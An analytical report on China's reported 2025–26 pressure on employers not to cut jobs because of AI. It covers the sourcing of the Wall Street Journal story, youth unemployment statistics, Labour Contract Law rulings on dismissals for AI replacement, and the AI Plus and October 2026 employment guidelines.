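# China's reported warnings to employers over AI-driven job losses

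## What was reported, and how firmly it is known

In late May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that China's Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security, which runs employment policy, had told employers not to cut jobs as they adopt artificial intelligence (AI). The message went mainly to technology companies, whose workforces are young. The ministry answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, which in August 2025 launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy and society. If the Journal is right, the government was urging firms to adopt AI while telling them to keep the employees whose work it might do.

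The ministry has published no such order. Almost everything known about the warning comes from one newspaper story, which other outlets repeated through June.

### The Wall Street Journal report

Hannah Miao and Raffaele Huang wrote the story, which ran in the Journal's print edition of 28 May 2026. It was online by 27 May, when the news site Semafor summarised it. They report that in the summer of 2025 Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees economic policy, asked large employers what AI would do to their workforces. Some answered that full adoption could remove 30% or more of their existing roles. The answers left him "shaken", according to Semafor's summary. In late 2025 the labour ministry gave its warning, and officials demanded that some firms prove AI had not caused their job cuts.

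Only some of the firms gave the 30% estimate, and it describes full adoption. It refers to roles, and a firm that automates a role may move the worker to another job. Since the firms are anonymous, nobody can convert the percentage into a number of workers.

Miao and Huang attribute the warning itself to unnamed "people familiar with the matter". A reader cannot tell whether these people work for the ministry or for the companies, or whether they heard the instruction themselves. The government did not reply to the reporters. The story also leaves out which firms received the warning and what would happen to any that ignored it.

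It is also somewhat unclear what the ministry forbade. According to Semafor, companies must not eliminate roles *because of* AI. Reuters columnist Chan writes in *China's job-first policy risks blunting AI gains* that the ministry told employers to refrain from firing people *as they embrace* AI. Semafor's wording would still let a firm cut staff when sales fall. Chan's, taken literally, covers any dismissal by a firm that is adopting AI, which by now means most large technology companies. The demand for proof narrows this difference. If a firm whose revenue is falling while it rolls out AI must show that AI played no part in its job cuts, it may find it safer not to cut at all, or not to do so visibly.

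The warning dates from late 2025, a few months after youth unemployment hit a record and roughly half a year before anyone outside read about it. Readers who saw the claim in June 2026 could easily have mistaken it for a new policy.

### How the claim travelled

Some of that confusion came from the retelling. On 9 June the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *China Is Planning for AI's Job Shock. America Isn't*, wrote that the government "has reportedly started to warn employers". "Reportedly" is fair, though the sentence doesn't name the Journal. "Started" is misleading, because it makes an instruction from the previous year sound current. An energy trade site republished a Bloomberg news story on a Workers' Daily editorial as *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights*, and that story contains the same sentence. Neither piece offers any evidence for the warning beyond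 that sentence. The Indian business newspaper Mint also carried the claim in June, but it is unclear whether it had its own source.

Other outlets changed the content of the warning. HR Brew's *World of HR*, a short item for personnel managers, said the government had warned companies to watch how they deploy AI and how it affects the workforce, which is much milder than telling them not to fire people. The Next Web's *China's state-run Workers' Daily calls for a 'dam' to protect labour rights* said employers were "not to cut jobs openly". Under that instruction, an employer could cut as many jobs as it liked if it did so quietly. Neither Chan nor Thorbecke includes "openly" or anything like it. Press reports of quiet layoffs at Chinese technology firms did appear in June, but they describe what companies did and don't show what the ministry told them.

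Chan's column of 17 June handles the sourcing best. A background note at the end identifies the ministry, the Journal and the date, and mentions that the sources were anonymous. But Chan opens the column with a stronger claim, that the government "has signalled it won't tolerate" mass layoffs, and bases the argument on it.

By mid-June, half a dozen outlets had reported the same claim, but they count as a single source, except possibly Mint, which may have reported it independently.

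### Has anyone official confirmed it?

No official confirmation or denial has turned up in English-language coverage since May, though the foreign press may have missed a statement in Chinese. The silence is weak evidence either way, because Chinese ministries often don't respond to foreign reports about them, whether true or false.

Officials' public actions are more useful evidence. In December 2025 Beijing's municipal labour bureau publicised an arbitration case in which, according to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*, it took the position that replacement by AI is not a valid ground for dismissal. On 27 January 2026 the ministry announced that official documents on AI and employment were coming. According to The Next Web, it also promised to speed up a system for monitoring AI's effects on jobs. The State Council's General Office, which ranks above the ministry, eventually issued the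 document on 23 October. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists 18 tasks, including mitigating job displacement and setting up a mechanism to assess the employment risks of AI adoption.

China's AI specialists had also come to rank job losses higher among the dangers of AI. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tracks how the country's AI policy community ranks these dangers. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, he reports that job losses rose from sixth of seven in 2024 to second in 2026.

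All this makes the Journal's story easier to believe, because the labour bureaucracy was working on the problem in the same months that the Journal says it was talking to companies. The ministry probably did press some large employers in late 2025. It is much less certain how many it spoke to and how hard it pressed them, and no public document addresses either question. The two most striking details, the 30% estimate and the demand for proof, rest entirely on the Journal's anonymous sources.

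### Instructions without a published text

The lack of a written order is only weak evidence against the story, because Chinese officials often steer companies without one. A ministry or city bureau calls managers to a meeting, or telephones them, and tells them what it expects. In banking this is called "window guidance". Regulators in other fields summon companies for "talks", which they only sometimes publicise. Companies tend to comply because the same officials, or their colleagues, decide on permits, subsidies and inspections.

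Officials can give spoken instructions quickly, reverse them easily and deny them later. Firms have to guess where the limit lies and whether it still applies, and they have little to contest in court because nothing is in writing. Outsiders usually learn of such instructions second-hand, if at all.

Two transport cases show how this works when jobs are at stake. In mid-2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city to restrict Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu. A letter that Sheehan quotes accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and the phrase spread on social media. According to an article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, the authorities then froze Baidu's approvals for new autonomous vehicles and its expansion into more cities for several months in the second half of 2024. Outsiders could see the effect of the freeze.

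The other case is closer to the reported warning. The Lawfare article cites an industry representative in Beijing who said in November 2025 that the food-delivery company Meituan had limited its rollout of autonomous delivery vehicles because of government pressure over jobs. Like the Journal's story, this is an anonymous account of an unwritten instruction, and it dates from about the same time. It concerns a different technology and kind of worker, so it cannot confirm the ministry's warning, but it suggests that a large Chinese platform could receive such a message in late 2025 and act on it.

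Informal pressure sometimes leads to written rules. Stephen G. gives the example of delivery apps. In September 2020 a magazine investigation into couriers' working conditions caused public outrage, and state media criticised the platforms. In the summer of 2021 regulators issued rules that loosened delivery deadlines and required that couriers earn at least the minimum wage. Those rules came less than a year after the investigation, and a similar interval separates the reported warning of late 2025 from the guidelines of October 2026.

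### Youth unemployment and how China measures it

Nearly every account of the warning mentions youth unemployment, which is the main reason to think the ministry had a motive. The figure comes from the National Bureau of Statistics, which surveys urban households every month. To count as unemployed, a person must meet three conditions, which Shao and Dong (2024), in *如何理解青年失业率统计口径调整？*, a note for the broker Guosen Securities, set out as follows:

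- the person has no work;
- the person has looked for work in the past three months;
- the person could start a suitable job within two weeks.

The rate is the number of people who meet all three, divided by the labour force, which is those people plus everyone in work. It is not a share of all young people, so someone who gave up looking four months ago drops out of both numbers. A graduate who drives for a ride-hailing app counts as employed. Such rules are normal in labour statistics, but they may help explain why many people believe the true figure is much higher, as Stephen G. notes.

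The series began in 2018 and covered everyone in the urban labour force aged 16 to 24, including students. The unemployment rate for this group reached 21.3% in June 2023. That August the bureau stopped publishing figures by age group, as DW's *China stops publishing youth unemployment data amid slump* (2023) records, and said it was reconsidering its method. Its spokesperson, Fu Linghui, said the bureau wanted to "optimize" the category but gave no timetable, according to *New Statistics amid Youth Employment Crisis?*, a commentary from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg.

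The bureau resumed publication in January 2024 with students excluded from the rate. Its head, Kang Yi, explained the change at a press conference that Kankanews, a Shanghai news outlet, reported in detail. On average in 2023, China's towns and cities together had nearly 62 million students aged 16 to 24 and about 34 million other people of that age. Kang argued that a student's main task is to study, and that the old rate had mixed students seeking part-time work with graduates who needed to earn a living. The bureau also added a rate for ages 25 to 29 because, it reasoned, many people now leave university only shortly before 24 and take some years to settle into a job.

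The first figure under the new method, for December 2023, was 14.9%. The fall from 21.3% does not show that the job market improved, because the bureau had changed whom it counted and December lies well outside the summer months, when new graduates push the rate up. Most of the 62 million students were probably never in the old rate, since a student who neither works nor looks for work is outside the labour force. Removing the rest lowers the rate only if they were unemployed more often than other young people. Chinese officials had a reasonable statistical case for the change, though they made it just after an embarrassing record. Figures from before and after the change are not comparable. One analyst quoted by Bloomberg (2024) at the time thought the new series was useful mainly for tracking changes from month to month.

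China's youth unemployment rate is high and swings strongly with the seasons. It reached 18.9% in August 2025, a record for the new method, and the ministry's reported warning came in the following months. By February 2026 the rate had fallen to 16.1%, according to Caixin Global's *China Youth Jobless Rate Falls to 16.1%, Extending Decline* (2026). It rose to 16.9% in March and fell to 16.3% in April (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Youth Unemployment Eases in April*). The April figure was the latest available when the Journal's story appeared. In May the rate fell to 15.6%, its lowest in eleven months (Sib-at, 2026, *China Youth Jobless Rate Falls to 11-Month Low*).

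Youth unemployment is usually lowest in June. The June 2026 rate of 14.9% fit that pattern, but it was the highest for any June since the bureau removed students from the measure, according to *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026). In July, as graduates entered the job market, the rate rose three points to 17.9%, according to Li (2026) in *China's youth unemployment rate rises as college graduates seek jobs*. In August it equalled the record of 18.9%, according to Cheng (2026) in *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*.

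The rate fell to 18.0% in September. Xiao Ning, who heads the bureau's population and employment department, attributed the fall to graduates finding jobs. In China News Service's *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026), Xiao also said the July and August increases were smaller than the year before. That is correct but not especially reassuring, because the rate was already higher in June than a year earlier and still reached the same peak. The latest figure, for October 2026, is 17.2%, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026).

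Urban unemployment has been much lower and steadier among older workers than among people at the start of their working lives. In October, the rate was 7.3% for ages 25 to 29 and 3.9% for ages 30 to 59, where it had stood since July. Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) reports a rate of 5.1% across all urban workers, which is below the government's target of around 5.5%. These figures cannot separate the effect of AI from that of weak demand.

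The number of new graduates is also at a record, with the Ministry of Education expecting 12.7 million in 2026, nearly 4% more than in 2025. The government's target for the whole year was a little over 12 million new urban jobs for workers of every age. The two figures are not exactly comparable, since some graduates go on to further study and others take over jobs from people who retire. Still, the graduates equal more than a third of the 34 million young urban non-students the bureau counted in 2023. A warning against dismissals does not directly protect these graduates, because an employer can decline to hire them without dismissing anyone.

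## What Chinese law says about replacing a worker with AI

The ministry's reported warning was unwritten, but employers must also obey a published statute, the Labour Contract Law, in force since January 2008. Although the law has no article on AI, it limits the grounds on which an employer can dismiss someone who has done nothing wrong. In three widely publicised cases, courts or arbitrators found that replacing a worker with AI did not meet the ground the employer had cited.

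Chinese employers have other lawful ways to dismiss workers replaced by AI, and an employer that loses a case usually just has to pay more. Some newspapers therefore overstated these decisions when they reported a general rule that Chinese firms cannot dismiss people because of AI.

### The lawful routes to a no-fault dismissal

The simplest route is Article 36, which lets an employer and a worker end the contract by agreement. If the employer proposed ending it, the worker receives severance, the statutory payment for a lawful no-fault dismissal. The employer needs no reason, so it can say openly that AI now does the job. But a worker who expects a court to award more can hold out for a better offer.

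If the worker refuses, the employer can turn to Article 40. Two of its three grounds concern illness and incompetence. The third, the objective-circumstances clause, is the one employers have used in AI cases. In the bilingual text from China Justice Observer (2012), it has three conditions:

- the objective circumstances on which the parties based the contract have changed greatly;
- the contract can therefore no longer be performed;
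- the employer and the worker have discussed changing the contract and failed to agree.

The employer must also give 30 days' written notice or pay an extra month's salary.

Article 41 covers layoffs of at least 20 people or at least 10% of the staff. One of its four grounds is that the firm changes its products, introduces a "major technological updating" or changes how it does business. The firm must first change workers' contracts, for example by moving people to other jobs, and can then lay off those it still does not need. It must give priority to keeping workers who have long or open-ended contracts and sole earners with dependants. If it hires again within six months, it must notify the people it laid off and prefer them to equally qualified outsiders.

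The statute thus lists new technology as a reason to dismiss many workers at once, but not as a reason to dismiss one. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees automates the work of five translators. Five people are too few for Article 41, so the company must either persuade them to leave or argue that the objective-circumstances clause applies. In each of the three well-known AI cases, the employer dismissed a single worker and made that argument.

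An employer cannot use Article 40 or 41 to dismiss someone who is pregnant, is on medical leave, or has worked there for 15 years and is within five years of retirement. Employers can generally let a fixed-term contract run out without proving that anything has changed, but they then owe severance unless the worker turned down a renewal on the same or better terms.

### Do mass layoffs need official approval?

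Chinese law requires an employer to report a planned mass layoff to the government but not to get its approval, though press reports sometimes say approval is needed. Thirty days ahead, the employer must explain the situation to the trade union or the whole staff and hear their opinions. It may go ahead after it then reports its plan to the local labour office.

Under a 2009 notice from Shanghai's labour bureau, an employer making the report submits the names of the people it wants to lay off, a record of its talks with staff and details of the money set aside for severance. The office accepts the report if the papers are complete.

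An employer used this route successfully in a Shanghai case that did not involve AI. *裁减2人也要报告政府合适吗?*, a note by the law firm Guantao, describes a company with 11 employees that laid off two because business was bad. The company had held a staff meeting and reported its plan, and the court found the dismissals lawful.

In practice, the difference between reporting and approval may be smaller than it looks, because the report gives officials advance notice of a layoff and they can then informally press the company to reconsider. The reported demand that firms explain their job cuts would be an example. It is also unclear what happens to a firm that fails to report. Guantao's study of 175 mass-layoff disputes from 2014 to 2017 recommended that legislators specify the consequences.

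### What the employer pays

Article 47 sets severance by a simple formula:

severance = years of service × monthly pay

Monthly pay is the worker's average over the 12 months before the dismissal. An incomplete year of service counts as a full year if it is six months or longer, and as half a year if it is shorter. For someone who earns more than three times the local average wage, the formula caps monthly pay at three times that average and service at 12 years.

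Chinese employers call the cost of an Article 40 dismissal without notice "N+1", meaning one month's pay for each of the N years worked plus one month's pay in place of notice. If the employer had no valid ground or skipped a required step, the dismissal is unlawful, and Article 87 doubles the severance to 2N. Under Article 48 the worker can instead demand the job back, and the employer must comply if the contract can still be performed. The workers in the three AI cases, Zhou, Liu and Wei, all asked for money.

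A worker who earned 20,000 yuan a month for five years would be owed 100,000 yuan in severance. A lawful dismissal would cost the company 120,000 yuan, including a month's pay in place of notice, and an unlawful one would cost 200,000. A company that expects to save a full salary every year may still be willing to pay that.

The penalty also depends heavily on length of service. After one year, N+1 and 2N both equal two months' pay, so a recent graduate whose employer has already paid N+1 may gain nothing from the doubling. Workers with long service gain the most, although concern about AI and jobs in China centres on the young.

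### Zhou, the Hangzhou quality supervisor

Zhou, 35, checked whether an AI model's answers to users were correct. In January 2025 his employer, a technology company, told him that AI had affected his project and offered him another job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. He refused the 40% pay cut, and the company ended his contract by email shortly before the Lunar New Year. Sina's *以AI替代为由“优化”员工，合法吗？* (2026), a repost of a China Youth Daily report, reports that Zhou won in arbitration, which Chinese workers must try before they can sue, then in a district court, and in April 2026 at the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court.

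Sina's *AI 来了≠该走了* (2026) reproduces the Hangzhou court's summary of the case. According to the summary, the company dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper. It had not closed a line of business or run into trouble, and AI being cheaper did not make his contract impossible to perform. The company had not negotiated properly either, because the job it offered him came with an unreasonably large pay cut. The court advised employers to try retraining first, then a reasonable transfer with compensation for extra travel or housing costs.

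The court was not convinced that AI had taken over Zhou's work, although English-language accounts say it did. Xu Zilin, a judge's assistant, told China Youth Daily that the company had not studied the job before cutting it and had no evidence that AI had replaced Zhou. The dismissal letter cited a reorganisation and a smaller project team, and did not mention AI. According to the judge Shi Guoqiang, the company made AI its main argument only once the dispute had begun. AI may therefore have been partly a pretext.

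Xu also said that AI had not yet reached the point of replacing workers' jobs. That claim was doubtful as a general statement even in 2026, and it will become more doubtful as models improve. A better-prepared employer could present logs and test results to show that a model does the worker's job. The employer would still have to answer the court's other point, that adopting AI was the company's own decision.

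The award of 261,695 yuan, reported in Sina's *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026), is harder to explain. According to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), Zhou joined the company in November 2022, and it offered him 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him. The court's summary confirms both salaries but not how long he worked there. Just over two years' service would give him two and a half months' severance, or 62,500 yuan. Twice that is 125,000 yuan, less than half the award.

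The sums do fit if the award was a top-up, as the China Youth Daily report suggests when it calls the arbitrators' award a "difference":

- The company's offer was N+1. Without the 25,000 yuan in place of notice, it contained 286,695 yuan in severance.
- Twice that severance is 573,390 yuan.
- Subtracting the original 311,695 yuan leaves 261,695, which matches the award to the yuan.

On this reading, Zhou was entitled to a total of about 573,000 yuan, more than double the figure in the headlines, and the company must have paid the first part separately. The severance equals about eleven and a half months' pay, which suggests more than a decade of service. None of the accounts explains how this fits with a 2022 starting date. Earlier years at a related company may have counted, or the date may be wrong.

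### Liu, the Beijing map-data worker

Liu's employer had a better argument than Zhou's did. Liu had collected map data by hand since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection with AI and closed his whole department. Late that year it dismissed him under the objective-circumstances clause. The arbitrators ruled for Liu. The employer then lost in two courts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

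Beijing's high court and its labour arbitration commission had defined a "major change" in guidance issued in April 2024. The change must be one the parties could not have foreseen when they signed the contract, and it must make the main terms impossible to carry out, or so costly that carrying them out would be plainly unfair. The examples in Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确* (2025) are natural disasters and changes in law or policy that force a firm to move or stop production. The arbitrators held that adopting AI is different because a company chooses to do it to compete, and that dismissing Liu for it passed an ordinary business risk on to him. The company also had too little evidence that it had discussed a new contract with him.

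The reasoning is open to challenge. Hardly anyone signing a contract for manual map work in 2009 could have foreseen that AI would do it 15 years later. If competitors have all automated, a company that refuses to follow may not survive, so its choice is less free than the ruling implies. The arbitrators answer that technology always changes and firms have to plan for it. That is a reasonable way to divide the risk, but it would exclude almost any decision to adopt AI, even one that follows a sudden advance.

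The official account doesn't give the amount of the award. Leodex's *Beijing rules AI automation cannot justify mass layoffs, orders compensation* puts it at 791,815 yuan. For 15 and a half years of service, that implies monthly pay of about 25,500 yuan, which is plausible, but the site is obscure and no better source confirms the number.

### Wei, the Guangzhou graphic designer

Wei had worked for a technology company for just over three years when it abolished the post of graphic designer, saying that AI could do the work. At the same time, it created posts for designers who handle whole projects. The company offered Wei a pay-off but could not prove that it had offered him one of the new jobs. Wei said in court that he would have taken one.

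Li Guijie (2026), in *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿*, reports that the arbitrators rejected Wei's claim and found nothing unlawful in the dismissal. So they accepted the company's argument that AI had replaced the job. The Nansha District Court disagreed, and the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld its judgment.

Zhao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了*, give the appeal court's reasons. The new posts showed that the company still needed designers. The company had not shown that it offered Wei any training, and talks about a pay-off did not count as talks about changing the contract. The company would have lost on that last point alone, even if the court had accepted that AI was a major change.

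When it dismissed Wei, the company paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of notice. The court ordered it to pay about 35,000 more because the dismissal was unlawful. Sina's *公司以AI取代为由裁员被判补赔3.5万* (2026) gives the same total, 76,000 yuan. Doubling the company's severance payment would have added only 33,000, so the court probably based its calculation on slightly higher pay.

It also seems to have let Wei keep the notice money on top of the doubled severance. In Zhou's case, the figures add up only if the notice money counted toward what the company owed. The two methods differ by a month's pay, and the statute does not clearly settle which is right.

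### Can a firm dismiss people because of AI?

After the Hangzhou ruling, Swezey (2026) reported for Bloomberg and Fortune under the headline "Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds". The headline has some basis, because the court said in a separate statement that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress.

The word "unilaterally" leaves room for agreement. Article 41 also expressly allows mass layoffs, which are unilateral, after major technological change, and a court statement about one man's dismissal cannot repeal that. Taylor Wessing points employers to both routes. The Hangzhou court was also more careful in its summary than in its statement, writing that introducing AI does not *necessarily* amount to a major change in objective circumstances.

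Chen Shiyuan, the judge who handled Wei's appeal, says in Guangming Online's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？* (2026) that there is no single answer to whether laying off workers because AI has replaced them is illegal. A court has to look at the particular industry and job and ask whether replacement by AI was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. It must then ask whether the work has disappeared for good, and whether training or a transfer could have allowed the contract to continue. Even an employer that meets these conditions must have tried to negotiate a new contract before dismissing the worker.

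A company that buys an AI tool to save on wages will almost always fail this test. A translation agency whose clients all switch to free AI translation within a few months would have a better case, since its clients made the decision. Zhou's employer made a similar argument on appeal, saying it had created his post for one project that new AI technology then undermined. But it had no evidence of serious harm to its business, so the ruling does not settle what would happen to a firm with such evidence.

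Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the statute needs to change. Li Guijie cites Yin Feiyang, a doctoral researcher at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, who argues that the objective-circumstances clause suits outside shocks but fits badly when an industry upgrades itself. Yin wants the law to require firms to find jobs for the workers they displace. Hong Guibin, a labour lawyer in Shanghai, thinks the law has no gap and judges only need to apply it to new facts.

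Hong is right that courts can decide these cases with the present text, but the text produces an odd result. A firm can cite technological change as a ground for dismissing twenty people but not for dismissing five.

### How much weight the published cases carry

The rulings that Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) called "a significant precedent" do not bind other courts, because Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier judgments. The Supreme People's Court issues a small number of "guiding cases" that lower courts are supposed to consult. The Hangzhou court and Beijing's labour bureau published these rulings as "typical cases", which rank lower and serve mainly to show judges, employers and the public how the authorities want the law applied.

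The rulings still matter, especially locally. Appeals from Hangzhou's district courts go to the court that decided Zhou's case, so judges there have a strong reason to follow its ruling. Judges in other provinces have less reason to do so, although a well-publicised ruling is safe to follow. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) called the Hangzhou ruling "an implicit warning to other employers". The timing supports that reading, since the court released the ruling on 28 April, just before International Workers' Day. Legal scholars welcomed it as reassuring for workers, according to Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026).

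In Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, expects courts to check from now on whether there was a real change in objective circumstances, whether the employer negotiated fairly, and whether it offered training or another job. Jiang represented the winning side, but this forecast matches what the judges in Hangzhou and Guangzhou said.

National guidance would carry more weight, but there seems to be none on this question so far. The Supreme People's Court's latest interpretation on labour disputes took effect on 1 September 2025 (Workers' Daily, 2025), but it is not known to deal with replacement by AI. The judges who explained the Hangzhou and Guangzhou rulings relied on the statutes and older definitions, and the Beijing arbitrators on their city's guidance.

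The published cases are also unreliable evidence of how often employers win. Officials choose typical cases to teach a lesson, and a ruling that let a firm replace someone with AI would undercut it. Sixth Tone and China Daily mention a fourth win for a worker, a Guangzhou designer in 2024, though this may be Wei's case under another date. The coverage includes no court judgment for an employer, only the arbitration decision that Wei later overturned.

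Courts may have ruled for employers in other cases that were not publicised. Hangzhou alone handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, nearly 62% more than the year before, and the court there says a growing number involve AI and big data. It has not said how many of those employers won.

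## The government's case for fast adoption and few layoffs

Chinese officials want firms to adopt AI quickly while keeping people in work, and they see no contradiction between the two. They argue that China needs AI for growth, and that AI creates occupations as well as destroying them. They also argue that if the state steers where firms use AI first, and how fast, new jobs can appear before too many old ones are gone. In *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”*, a commentary in the official Science and Technology Daily, Yuan Zhenshan (2026) writes that the government wants workers to be able to respond sooner and is not trying to slow the technology down.

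Demography is a large part of the growth argument. China's population aged 15 to 64 peaked in 2013, and pay rose quickly as workers became scarcer. Cai Fang (2025), in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, reports that average real wages grew 128% between 2006 and 2021, compared with 57% worldwide. An ageing country can keep growing if each worker produces more, and officials expect AI to make that possible. AI is also a sizeable industry. Xinhua puts the size of the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) in 2025. By the end of that year, over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI.

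### The AI Plus targets

The adoption targets come from the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the main policy document for AI Plus:

- By 2027, new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) should have a "penetration rate" above 70%. AI should by then have spread widely through science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation.
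- By 2030, the rate should exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society. This goal has no number.

Zhou Min, deputy head of the State Information Centre, told Jia Jiye (2025) of China Youth Daily that AI Plus marks a move from technical breakthroughs to using AI throughout the economy.

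The targets measure AI use, so giving every employee an AI assistant helps to meet them just as much as replacing employees with agents. In principle, a firm can therefore adopt AI fast without dismissing anyone. But unlike an agent that does a whole job, an assistant usually doesn't save the firm a salary.

The State Council promises "new job openings" in the opening section. It also asks for more training in AI skills and for assessments of the risk to jobs, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. The State Council also asks officials to steer "innovation resources" towards uses of AI that are likely to create jobs. Hunan province copied the last two requests into its own AI Plus plan in October 2025. The State Council sets percentages and deadlines for adoption but not for employment.

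### From a promise in January to guidelines in October

Concern about AI and jobs predates the AI Plus targets. In September 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued general employment guidelines that called on officials to "proactively respond" to AI's effect on employment, according to Zhou Jin's *Steps taken for evolving job market* (2024). At a press conference on 27 January 2026, the labour ministry promised a document devoted to AI. Xinhua's *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reported the promise but gave no details of what employers would have to do.

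At the same press conference, the ministry promised a new five-year employment plan and defended its record. Li Lei (2026) reports in *New policies seek to boost employment* that the ministry credited the stable job market of 2025 partly to 33.6 billion yuan in "job stabilization refunds", which return part of a firm's unemployment-insurance premiums if it has laid off few people. Under a 2025 notice from the labour ministry and two other agencies, large firms can reclaim up to 30% of a year's premiums and smaller ones up to 60%. A firm with more than 30 insured staff qualifies if its layoff rate was no higher than the government's unemployment target. With a target of around 5.5%, a company with 1,000 employees could lay off about 55 and still qualify. The refund is also small next to the salaries a firm could save with AI, because it is a share of premiums, not wages.

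In June, the State Council issued the employment plan for the years to 2030, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026). The item devoted to AI is entirely optimistic and covers new ventures, new ways for people and machines to work together, and AI's power to create jobs. Near the end of the plan, the State Council asks for research into AI's effect on employment and a system to detect and handle the risks. Employers may pay more attention to another item, under which officials are to treat the number of jobs a project creates as "an important reference" when they judge investments.

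The plan also aims for 10 million subsidised training places a year, according to Zhang Ying's legal commentary *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026). By the ministry's count, subsidised training already reached more than 11 million job seekers in 2025, so the target is not an expansion.

In July the ministry that had reportedly warned employers about AI joined three other agencies in publishing a plan to use AI in their own field, including job matching, social insurance and employment monitoring. Li Jie (2026), in *加快推进人工智能在人社领域应用发展*, reports a goal of about 50 high-value applications by 2027. The agencies also promised to speed up a system for assessing AI's effect on jobs.

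Jiangsu, a large manufacturing province, acted before the central government. In September, its officials said they would explore a minimum rate of human participation in labour-intensive industries. They also said they would explore an unemployment buffer period, which would give workers early notice and help with a new job before AI displaces them. The same month, the industry ministry published a plan for AI in software that Yicai, a financial news outlet, described as promoting "employment-friendly" development of that industry. The General Office of the State Council completed its guidelines on 16 October and published them a week later.

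### What the October guidelines ask of employers

The General Office addressed the October guidelines, formally titled *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026), to provincial governments and central ministries, not to companies. Many of the 18 tasks aim to create jobs through loans for eligible AI firms, support for start-ups, new occupations such as AI trainer, and data-labelling work for the poorer central and western provinces. Fewer tasks might restrain employers, and their wording is mostly soft.

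Task 6 gives priority to using AI in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. This is sensible, since a robot that fills a vacancy displaces nobody. Beijing News' *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026) cites a robot maker who says clothing factories constantly need to replace people who retire or leave. But firms already have good reason to automate jobs they cannot fill, so the priority changes their behaviour only if officials also hold back other uses of AI.

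**Caution in labour-intensive industries.** Under the same task, officials are to manage the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries "steadily and cautiously", and to keep the effect on workers as small as possible. The General Office names no industries and sets no pace. Jiangsu has listed a minimum rate of human participation as something to explore, which would set a numerical standard. A binding rate would come close to a legal limit on automation, but the province has not published a rate so far.

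The General Office "encourages" firms to "explore" an unemployment buffer period when they introduce AI on a large scale. According to Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026), the term had never appeared in a national policy document before. The General Office's text sets no minimum length for the buffer and no rule on pay during it.

Beijing News describes a Ms Guo in Guangdong, who translated and checked subtitles for short dramas sold abroad. At first she corrected AI drafts. Later her employer gave the whole job to AI to save money, and she negotiated another month of work while she looked for a new job. A buffer of that length would add little to the month's notice or pay that Article 40 already requires. A longer one would help more, especially if it came with training for an open job.

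The General Office does not specify whether employers or the state would pay for the buffer period. If an employer pays wages for, say, six months after the work has gone, the buffer adds to its firing cost, meaning everything a dismissal costs an employer. If the state pays, the buffer is a form of income support. The guidelines contain no budget, and funding for buffer periods, retraining and income support remains unspecified, according to an AI-generated digest on the page of Zhang and Fan's (2026) Caixin article, *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*.

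**Job-risk assessment.** Task 7 comes closest to a hard requirement. Officials reviewing an AI project must assess its risk to jobs if it falls in the field of "market access" and could cause a "relatively large" shock to employment. The General Office doesn't define "relatively large". Market access roughly means activities that a firm needs permission to enter. Driverless taxis would presumably qualify. A software company that replaces its translators with a chatbot doesn't need permission, so there may be no review in which officials could assess the risk. For all other AI projects, officials are to assess the risk "in light of actual conditions", which leaves the decision to them.

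Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang, shows what such assessments can look like. By the end of November 2025 it had assessed 13 major projects under an older scheme not specific to AI. The developer submits its own evaluation, the labour bureau makes another, and outside experts join if necessary. The county put one project, an operating platform for a virtual power plant, on hold, partly because it would support too few local jobs. For another, it found that AI data modelling would require talent from outside the county and began to plan training. In both cases officials considered what the project would bring to Tiantai. Counting the jobs that an AI product removes elsewhere would be much harder.

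Zhang Ying also notes that if AI lets three people do the work of ten, seven are surplus although no job title has disappeared. An assessment that relies on what companies report would miss this. It could even leave honest firms worse off, because a firm that admits to replacing people with AI gives them evidence for a lawsuit, while one that cites poor performance or a reorganisation may face only questions about procedure.

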